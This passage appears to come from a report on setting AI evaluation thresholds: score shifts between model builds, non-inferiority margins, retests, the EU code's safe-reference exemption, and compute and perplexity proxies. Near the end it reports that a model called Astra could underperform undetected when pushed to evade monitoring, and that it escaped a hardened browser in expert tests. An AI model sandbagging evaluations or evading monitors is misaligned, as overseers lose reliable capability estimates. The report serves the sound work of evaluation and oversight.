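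The usual remedy is to match systems on several abilities at once. Zheng and Yang allowed for as many as 128 separate dimensions and still could not be sure they had removed every difference in capability. In the HarmBench audit, matching on narrower categories reduced the number of flagged questions from 13 to one. But each added dimension can also hide a real bias. If one family loses points on every question with lettered options, a flexible enough statistical model will treat "answering with letters" as another ability the family lacks, and those questions will no longer be flagged.

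## Designing a threshold that avoids false rejection

Screening for DIF can find unfair questions, but the evaluator still has to decide where to set the threshold and what to do with a system that just misses it. A qualification gate is meant to admit capable systems of any build and few incapable ones. Nobody appears to have published a trial of retests, alternative formats or appeals at an AI gate, so the case for them is based on calculation and on practice in other fields.

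### State the standard as an outcome

A standard such as "at least as good as our current software" includes any advantage the current software gets from the way it was built. A hospital could instead state the result it needs, such as serious errors in no more than one note in 1,000.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important various cognitive capabilities were to their tasks. They argue that people who do a job can describe what it requires, even though they can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar AI system will do, and that the work changes more slowly than AI does. The method produces relative weights for the capabilities, so a buyer can use it to choose systems for a pilot but not to set a pass mark.

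A test must also be able to establish the outcome. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that random sampling can estimate a system's average performance in a stated setting without any knowledge of how the system works, so the method also applies to systems built in unfamiliar ways. But in general no practical number of tests can certify that a system never fails, because all its errors might be in the untested cases. A hospital can therefore test for "one serious error in 1,000 notes, on last year's mix of consultations", but not for "never gets a dose wrong".

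Certifying several settings at once can be expensive. To estimate performance within ε in each of *m* departments, the hospital may need a number of notes proportional to m/ε², so 12 departments could require 12 times as many notes as one. If the departments' cases overlap enough, a shared sample can serve them all, and the number grows only with

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error and V is small when one sample can represent every department well.

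Cost is the main argument against outcome standards. Even if a system makes no serious errors, the hospital has to check about 3,000 notes to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Most buyers will run a cheaper test and infer the outcome from the score. Suppose the 70% pass mark on 200 questions was chosen because systems in the reference family had to score about that much to do the job acceptably. The buyer still doesn't know whether systems from other families need the same score.

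### Calibrate on several builds and leave one out

To find out, the buyer needs systems from several families that already meet the outcome standard. The check then goes like this:

1. Set one family aside.
2. Choose the questions and the pass mark using the other families.
3. Count how many competent systems in the family set aside would fail.
4. Repeat for each family.

The buyer should look at the worst family's failure rate as well as the average. If one system in five comes from a family whose competent members fail 35% of the time, and competent systems from other families fail 2% of the time, the overall rate is under 9% and looks tolerable.

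*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) shows what this check can catch. It chose questions that separated 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google especially well, then used them to rank one model each from the Mistral, Qwen and Nova families. On five of nine measures, the short test put the three new models in the right order. On two measures from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, it ordered about two thirds of the pairs wrongly, with no sign of a problem in the results. Three models is a very small sample, but a buyer who had not held out those families would have had no reason to doubt the questions.

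Other results are more reassuring. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) held out all 321 models in the Mixtral family, whose architecture differs from most others, and calibrated a science test on 3,296 other models. The average error in predicted scores rose only from about 3.3 points to 4.5. When the paper calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones, the error in scores was similar but the error in ability estimates rose more, so a buyer should repeat the check as new models appear. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that estimates of question difficulty barely changed when it removed any one of 12 models (the lowest correlation was about 0.91). This is a weaker check because the removed model's relatives may still be in the sample.

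Models related to the held-out family can also stay in the data by accident. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) warns that sorting models by name misses fine-tuned versions with uninformative names, which makes an unseen family look easier to predict than it is. The procedure also needs competent systems from each family, which are the hardest thing to find for a new build.

### Scales based on what a question demands

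A buyer can also set a threshold without a reference system's score. The demand levels in the Joint Research Centre's study of general-purpose models come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method with 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) stress in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that they calculate a system's ability without using any other model's results. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of their natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 on that scale. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

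Scales that come from comparing many models are less stable. The ADeLe Team points out that three studies of language models' scores found different numbers of underlying abilities (three, one and two), largely because they covered different models and benchmarks. Such scales can still be useful. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used data on 55 models to predict how other models would score on 112 unseen tasks. With 16 questions per new model, the predictions were within 7 points on average. A buyer could use them to draw up a shortlist, but an error of 7 points is too large for deciding whether a system scores above or below 70%.

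To set a threshold with ADeLe, the hospital would rate its own tasks on ADeLe's scales and require abilities well above those ratings, because a system whose ability only equals a task's demand fails half the time. If the log-odds of success fall by 1.5 with each additional level of demand, a 90% success rate requires an ability about 1.5 levels above the demand.

An absolute scale does not remove a score shift, however, because the system still has to answer questions in some format. If it loses a fifth of its correct answers to that format, as on the letter-only test, its estimated ability falls by about a third of a level at the same slope. In the Joint Research Centre's study, GPT-4o missed the suggested cutoff by only a tenth of a level.

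The scales also work less well on unfamiliar material. Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, their predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on familiar tasks but 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Most of that drop came from the reasoning models, the newest type of model in the study.

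### Test for non-inferiority within a stated margin

A pass mark of 70% is five points below the reference system's 75%. Used as a simple cutoff, it admits a system whose true rate is exactly 70% about half the time. Drug regulators use a stricter approach when a new medicine only has to be nearly as good as an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, starts from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and asks the trial to disprove it:

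H₀: C − T ≥ M, against H₁: C − T < M

C is the effect of the existing treatment, T is the effect of the new one, and M is the non-inferiority margin. The new treatment passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M.

The FDA bases the margin on the existing treatment's benefit. Reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, was compared with streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, or at least 2.1 by a cautious estimate. The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of the cautious figure, so the margin was 1.05 points. Reteplase met it and won approval. A hospital could likewise work out how much its current software reduces errors compared with typing notes by hand, then decide how much of that benefit it is willing to lose.

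The European Medicines Agency says no single rule for choosing the margin covers every case, but it wants developers to fix the margin in advance and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. AI researchers have begun to do something similar. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on 542 coding tasks, because the smallest gain from moving to a larger model was 5.2 points, and showed that its verdicts held for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. *PRISM* (2026) used a margin of 7 points but describes the result as exploratory, because the margin was set after the results and nobody had shown that a 7-point difference was negligible.

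*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It used a margin of 2 points, which was also the smallest its data could resolve, and it recommends a smaller one where wrong actions have serious consequences. A buyer who chooses a smaller margin also needs more data, because a test with too few questions rejects nearly every system. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared two versions of an agent on 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10. The average difference in reward across all runs was zero, but four of the six configurations failed the test because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin.

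The same thing would happen in the 70% example. If the reference and a newcomer each have a true rate of 75% and take 200 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points when their errors are unrelated. To get the upper end of the interval below five points, the newcomer has to beat the reference by about 3.5 points. It will do so 21% of the time, so a strict non-inferiority test would falsely reject it the other 79%.

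Giving both systems the same questions narrows the interval most when their errors are similar. For a 90% chance of passing, an equally capable newcomer needs about 630 questions if its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the reference's, and about 1,420 if the correlation is 0.1. An evaluator who sets the test length using models from the reference family will therefore make the test too short for a system whose errors are less like the reference's.

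A new system that loses six points because of how it was built already falls outside a five-point margin, so the evaluator has to remove that shift first. Careless testing causes the opposite problem, false acceptance. The FDA warns that sloppy trials tend to shrink the difference between treatments, which makes a worse treatment look acceptable. Similarly, a grader that reverses one verdict in five at random shrinks an eight-point gap to 4.8 points, which is inside the margin. One safeguard is to include a system already known to be too weak and check that it fails.

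### Allow other formats and scaffolds

An evaluator can remove a suspected shift by letting a system answer in another format, work in another scaffold or train on the task before the test. One objection is that developers will abuse this by asking for whatever raises the score, which could let an incapable system pass. They might ask for answer options to eliminate, 20 attempts with the best one counted, or a scaffold that does much of the task itself.

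The test should allow a system only the resources it will have when deployed. If the buyer will run the system once per note, the developer can't submit the best of 20 attempts. If the developer's scaffold checks each dose against a database, the test can include that check, provided the buyer will receive the scaffold and pay for the computation it uses. The approval should cover only the setup that was tested, because otherwise a developer could pass with one scaffold and deliver another.

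By the same rule, a system deserves a low score if the cause of that score will still be present after deployment and will make the system's results worse.

| Why the system lost points | What will happen in use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote answers in words, and the test read only letters | Clinicians will read the answers | Accept the words |
| It wrote answers in words, and the test read only letters | Software that reads only letters will receive the answers | The failure is deserved, unless the developer supplies a working converter |
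| It called a tool that the test's scaffold lacked | The buyer will use a scaffold that has the tool | Retest in that scaffold |
| It ran out of tokens | The buyer will impose the same limit | The failure is deserved |
| It missed a drug allergy in a long record | Patients will have long records | The failure is deserved |

The rule works less well when the buyer doesn't yet know how staff will use the system, or when a regulator is approving it for many different buyers. In either case, the evaluator can report a separate result for each likely setup. The rule also doesn't stop developers from practising on the questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* warns that developers could optimise for questions they expect a test to select, and suggests recalibrating the question bank periodically.

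### Send near misses to a second test

Testing every system in several formats takes a lot of work, so the evaluator can use the extra formats only for near misses. Manufacturers have long inspected goods this way. Under the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), an inspector with a batch of 5,000 items checks 34 of them. The batch passes if none is defective and fails if four or more are. If one to three are defective, the inspector checks another 34 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain three or fewer defective items in total. A later sampling standard from ISO (2017), the international standards body, limits both the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one.

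For the 70% pass mark, suppose a system scoring 70% or more passes at once and one scoring below 60% fails. A system in between takes 200 new questions in a format suited to it and must score 70% on those. Unlike the inspector, the evaluator then ignores the first score, because the first format may have distorted it.

The capable system that loses six points averages 69% on the first test (standard deviation 3.27 points) and 75% on the second (standard deviation 3.06 points).

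- It scores below 60% on the first test with probability Φ((60 − 69) / 3.27) ≈ 0.003.
- It scores between 60% and 70% with probability 0.620 − 0.003 = 0.617.
- It fails the second test with probability Φ((70 − 75) / 3.06) ≈ 0.051.

Its chance of rejection is therefore

0.003 + 0.617 × 0.051 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%, down from about 62% with a single test.

Now take an incapable system with a true rate of 62% in either format and a standard deviation of 3.43 points. It passes the first test 0.99% of the time and lands between 60% and 70% about 71% of the time, which gives it another 0.99% chance. Its total chance of acceptance is

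0.0099 + 0.71 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%, up from about 1.0%. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | Capable system rejected | 62% system accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One test, pass mark 70% | 62% | 1.0% |
| One test, pass mark 63% | 3% | 39% |
| Pass mark 70%, second test in the same format | 39% | 1.7% |
| Pass mark 70%, second test in a suitable format | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Pass mark 71% on both tests, second in a suitable format | 7% | 0.75% |

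Lowering the pass mark helps the capable system just as much but also passes 39% of the incapable ones. The third row shows that a second chance alone isn't enough, and most of the improvement comes from changing the format.

These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, that the questions are independent, that the second set is as hard as the first, and that the new format restores all six points to the capable system's score and adds none to the incapable one's. If the format restores only three points, the capable system's rejection rate is about 17%. If it gives the 62% system three points that it won't have in use, that system's acceptance rate rises to about 6%. Systems closer to the threshold gain more from a second attempt, so one with a true rate of 66% passes 21% of the time instead of 12%. Whether that matters depends on how much worse a 66% system is at the job.

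The lower limit of 60% mainly saves money. Removing it would raise the 62% system's chance of passing only slightly, to 2.0%. But with the limit in place, a capable system that loses 15 points would fail more than half the time, usually without reaching the second test. An evaluator should therefore waive the limit if the outputs show an obvious format problem. The number of attempts matters much more than the limit. Given ten fresh tests, the 62% system would have almost a 10% chance of passing at least one.

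### Correct for several routes

An evaluator might instead offer every system three routes from the start, such as lettered answers, free text and the developer's own scaffold, and accept a pass on any of them. If an incapable system has a 1% chance on each route and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of routes, so each gets a third of 1%. *PRISM* handled five claims in the same way, by dividing its 5% error rate by five.

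In the running example, this correction raises the pass mark on each route from 70% to about 71.3%. A capable system then fails the route that suits it 11% of the time instead of 5%, though it might still pass another route. To bring that failure rate back to 5%, the evaluator needs about 240 questions per route instead of 200, with a pass mark of about 70.5%.

Statisticians often prefer the Holm method, which relaxes the standard for each later comparison once an earlier one has succeeded. It makes no difference here because a system needs to pass only one route. Because the same system takes all three routes, its results will usually be correlated, so the true total is probably below 3% and the correction is stricter than necessary.

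A simpler solution is for each developer to choose one route before the test, using practice questions to see which suits the system. The system then gets one attempt with a 1% chance of false acceptance, so no correction is needed.

### Set a separate threshold for each family

If a buyer can't change the test, the remaining option is to change the pass mark. A family known to lose six points could have a pass mark of 64% instead of 70%. This costs nothing to run, and it can correct a shift even if nobody has found the cause. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. The table shows what happens at 64% if the family's true loss isn't six points.

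| True loss | System with a true rate of 75% rejected | System with a true rate of 62% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | almost never | 28% |
| 3 points | 0.6% | 8% |
| 6 points | 6% | 1% |
| 9 points | 28% | 0.1% |

A good estimate of the loss requires testing many systems. Suppose the buyer tests each available member of the family once in the original format and once in a suitable one, with 200 questions each time, and that the true loss varies between members with a standard deviation of four points. Testing four members gives an estimate accurate to about six points either way, which is too imprecise to be useful here. An estimate accurate to within two points requires about 36 members.

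If the buyer can run that comparison, it can usually test the new system in the suitable format directly, which corrects for that system's own loss instead of its family's average. Separate thresholds also give developers a reason to claim that their system belongs to the family with the lowest threshold. Such thresholds make most sense when the family is large and stable, the test is fixed, and the buyer has recent estimates but only the old scores to work with.

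### Record the reasons and allow appeals

A developer can't challenge a threshold without knowing where it came from. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, publishes the value, origin and supporting evidence for every number that decides a rating. Many of the entries reveal weaknesses in the scheme. For example, each rating band is 12.5 points wide only because the scheme divides 100 by eight, and the severity weights are uncalibrated. However, changing several of these settings together moved the final rating by at most one band.

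A similar record for the 70% pass mark would give the outcome it stands for, the families used to set it, the result for each family left out, the margin, and the formats and scaffolds allowed. It should also give the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates separately. *Challenging the Norm*, a study of human exams, recommends judging exams by how many candidates they classify correctly, and reports that 50-question exams classified 95% of candidates correctly on average when no more than 5% failed. But if those failures were deserved, passing everyone would also classify at least 95% correctly. This is a good reason to follow the study's other recommendation and consider the balance between wrong passes and wrong failures.

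For an appeal, the evaluator could give the developer the failed system's outputs and ask for a specific cause, such as correct answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The evaluator would then test that explanation on fresh questions, under the rule about what the deployed system will have. Reading the outputs would have exposed the ScienceQA scoring problem within minutes. If the appeal succeeds, the evaluator should fix the test and also rescore earlier failures, since a small developer may have had the same problem but lacked the staff to contest it.

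Appeals introduce their own bias, because only developers whose systems failed will make them. If appeals are the only check, systems that passed by luck will keep their approval, and corrections will only increase the number of systems admitted. The evaluator can offset this by re-examining a random sample of passes as carefully as the appeals, and withdrawing approval from any system that fails.

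## Thresholds that trigger safeguards when a model crosses them

When crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, developers have little reason to ask for retests, other formats or appeals after a low score, so the evaluator has to find out why the model scored low.

A safety evaluator can test a model in several setups, such as different formats or scaffolds, and impose safeguards if it reaches the threshold in any of them. A buyer who accepted systems by the same rule would have to worry about weak ones passing by luck. Suppose a dangerous model reaches the threshold 40% of the time in each setup and a harmless one 2% of the time, with independent results. With one setup, the evaluator misses the dangerous model 60% of the time. Using three reduces that to 0.6³, or about 22%, but raises the share of harmless models that get needless safeguards from 2% to about 6%.

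### Safe reference models in the EU code

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the EU code's rules for comparing a new model with a safe reference. They apply to one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can serve as the safe reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the code's full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and reported this to the EU's AI Office.
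2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risk is unacceptable.

An older model can therefore become a reference without ever having gone through the full assessment. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three further conditions:

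1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark. These must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

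The developer must also account for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This requires the new model to score clearly below the reference, which is in tension with the allowance for a negligible margin of error that lets it score slightly above. The code gives no number for either margin.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the code requires for a developer's most capable models. It still has to run its own evaluations. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

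The code makes a looser comparison for security, waiving the duty to protect a model from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The waiver specifies no benchmarks or margin of its own, and "inferior" is hard to apply to a model that is worse than the downloadable one at mathematics but better at virology.

### How a more capable model could qualify

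Suppose the benchmark has 400 questions on hacking and the safe reference scored 60%. A new model is more capable, and would average 65% if it had the reference's build. But it loses six points to its own build, so it averages 59%, with a standard deviation of 2.46 points. Its chance of scoring no higher than the reference is

Φ((60 − 59) / 2.46) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 0.66

Without the shift, the chance would be about 2%. The table shows how a safety margin affects this model and a less capable one that is built like the reference and averages 57%.

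| Highest score that qualifies | More capable model, different build | Less capable model, same build |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no margin) | 66% | 89% |
| 57% (three-point margin) | 21% | 50% |
| 54% (six-point margin) | 2% | 11% |

A margin as large as the shift brings wrongful exemptions back to 2%, but it also denies exemption to most models that should get it. A developer who expects only random error will choose a smaller margin.

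Because the code requires a low score on every benchmark, adding benchmarks makes a wrongful exemption less likely. With five such benchmarks and independent noise, the more capable model would qualify for exemption about 12% of the time if it lost six points on each, and about 76% of the time if it lost nine. Varying the formats helps more here than adding benchmarks. If one of the five used a format that did not lower the model's score, the model would qualify less than 2% of the time, however many points it lost on the other four.

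An advantage in how the reference model was built causes the same problem. If the reference had trained heavily on multiple-choice questions and the new model hadn't, the reference's score would be too high a threshold, and an equally capable new model could stay below it.

### Which clauses guard against it

The code's best protection is a short requirement that developers run these benchmarks under the same rules as their other evaluations. Those rules, in Appendix 3, require at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute, writing better prompts and fine-tuning the model. Giving both models the same prompt isn't enough if a short round of fine-tuning would recover the new model's six points.

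Appendix 3 also requires enough engineering support to inspect the results and fix software bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a model's score. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

The rules on known differences offer weaker protection. The final text lists capabilities, tendencies and safeguards but not architecture or training data, although "other reasonable grounds" could cover those two. The developer must still tell the AI Office how the new model's architecture and training differ from those of its other models. But a developer can act only on differences it knows about, and a score shift is easy to overlook until someone tests for it.

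The report to the AI Office must justify the exemption, explain how the developer elicited and scored the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the scoring program misreads one answer in five, five samples will include at least one misread answer about 67% of the time. If it misreads one in 20, that falls to 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect a problem.

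The exemption removes the outside evaluators, who are among the people most likely to find that the developer has underestimated the model. The developer must still monitor the model after release, so users or researchers could discover the capability later. Appendix 2 also doesn't expressly stop a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next, which would let minor increases add up over several generations.

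During development, the code also allows lighter tests that don't have to follow Appendix 3. A low score on such a test could postpone a fuller assessment, but the code always requires one before release. The exemption is safest for a smaller or lightly modified version of the reference, because the two models are built in mostly the same way and a shift is likely to affect both.

### Safeguards unless the developer can rule a capability out

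Some developers impose safeguards whenever they can't rule out a dangerous capability, which avoids relying on a reference score. They need evidence that the capability is absent before exempting a model, so an inconclusive test leads to safeguards.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, in August 2026.

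OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, and says the company will revise the framework.

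On 1 September, OpenAI reached a firmer verdict that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the material in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards on 3 September.

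If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. But one case can't show how often the rule imposes safeguards on harmless models. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 describes one such case. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the lower level of safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from its capability thresholds.

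METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and describes capability thresholds as a common element of those policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the version of Anthropic's policy released in February 2026 as substantially updated. In April, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because readers had found the wording about doubling the rate of progress unclear.

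Google DeepMind starts extra work before a model reaches the critical level. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical one. Since April 2026, the company's framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant.

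In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says it can't rule out that the unmitigated model is *approaching* critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. This trigger is more cautious than waiting until a model might have reached those levels. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *Gemini 4 Argon* in his newsletter thezvi, notes that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe.

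### How much the rule helps with a score shift

Suppose a developer treats a 20% success rate on hacking tasks as dangerous and tests a model on 100 independent tasks. The model's true rate is 24%, so it needs safeguards. The table shows how often each of three rules would fail to trigger them, first with no score shift and then with a build that lowers the model's test score by ten points.

| When the developer imposes safeguards | Escapes with no shift | Escapes after losing ten points |
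|---|---|---|
| Only if the test shows the rate is above 20% (28 or more successes) | 80% | almost always |
| If the score reaches 20% (20 or more successes) | 15% | 94% |
| Unless the test rules out a rate of 20% (14 or more successes) | 0.5% | 46% |

The rule-out approach is by far the best of the three, and it handles random error well. But it still fails to trigger safeguards for the shifted model almost half the time, because the calculation assumes that the test shows everything the model can do. Adding tasks would make this worse, since the shifted model averages 14%.

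A model might also fail every time. If it has no successes in 60 independent trials, the formula used earlier for false rejections gives a 95% upper bound on its success rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9%. That may be far too high for comfort. An attacker who can try 50 times with a 4.9% chance each time will succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 60 trials 55% of the time, and getting the upper bound below 1% would take 299 trials without a success.

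The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of six tasks make 60 trials, but if the model either always solves a task or never does, they give no more information than six trials would. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can solve is then 39%.

Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions of the test. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 60 failures at 10 million would not show whether an attacker using 50 million would fail. A model may also underperform without disclosing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

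A developer can rule out a capability with some confidence only after trying hard to elicit it in several ways. Developers know less about which elicitation methods work on a new kind of model, which is a good reason to require a wider margin below the threshold before exempting it from safeguards.

### Training compute as a proxy

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by basing the threshold on something other than a test score. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training compute is easy to estimate before training starts, and an unfamiliar answer format or a badly chosen scaffold can't lower it.

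For a conventional Transformer, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, which is just below the threshold. Training on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. The two models would probably be almost equally capable.

Differences in training methods matter much more. If one developer's method needs a third as much compute as another's to reach the same capability, its model could match a rival trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations using 8 × 10²⁴. Only the rival would face the EU's presumption.

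Distillation has a similar effect. By the rule of thumb, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model that outscored GPT-4o in the Joint Research Centre's study would have to train on about 120 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as a better scaffold or a larger inference budget.

The compute threshold is also too broad. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, because the Act concerns capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they warn that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They suggest raising it, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds that take capabilities into account. A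 right to contest helps a developer whose model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold.

Some companies use compute thresholds to comply with the law and other thresholds to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal compute thresholds and says that the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

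### Perplexity as a proxy

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a measure that would pick up gains in training efficiency as well as compute. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.80, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 45% (the geometric mean).

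Pachocki published OpenAI's results for its base models. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text was a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
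| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't specify |

He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

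The measure avoids several causes of a score shift, because the model doesn't have to choose a letter, call a tool or follow instructions, and a refusal can't lower its score. Developers can also track the measure across many generations of models, whereas most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself:

- **Comparison between developers.** They use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data.
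- **Distance from real tasks.** Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- **Progress outside initial training.** Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- **An unknown floor.** No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go.

The last of these makes it hard to know how far apart to set successive limits. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 20% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes 40%. If the floor is 0.50, the shares are 13% and 20%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

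OpenAI's results show how serious the third weakness is. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models alike, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of reasoning and other training after the initial stage.

### Two tokenizers and one limit

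Some tokenizers produce longer tokens than others, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. Suppose regulators require safeguards for any model with a log-perplexity of 0.85 or lower, and two developers test their models on the same text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average length of a token | 4.0 bytes | 4.6 bytes |
| Reaches the limit of 0.85? | Yes | No |
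| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.282 |

A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. To compare the models fairly, the regulator can convert their scores to bits per byte:

bits per byte = nats per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Model A scores 0.80 / (4.0 × 0.693) ≈ 0.289 bits per byte, and model B scores 0.90 / (4.6 × 0.693) ≈ 0.282. Model B predicts the text better, but only model A gets safeguards. On a million bytes of text, model A makes 250,000 predictions with a total error of 200,000 nats, while model B makes about 217,000 with a total error of about 196,000 nats.

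A limit of 0.85 nats per token with model A's tokenizer is equivalent to 0.85 × 4.6 / 4.0 ≈ 0.98 with model B's. A developer could therefore avoid the limit by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens. Stating the limit in bits per byte would prevent this.

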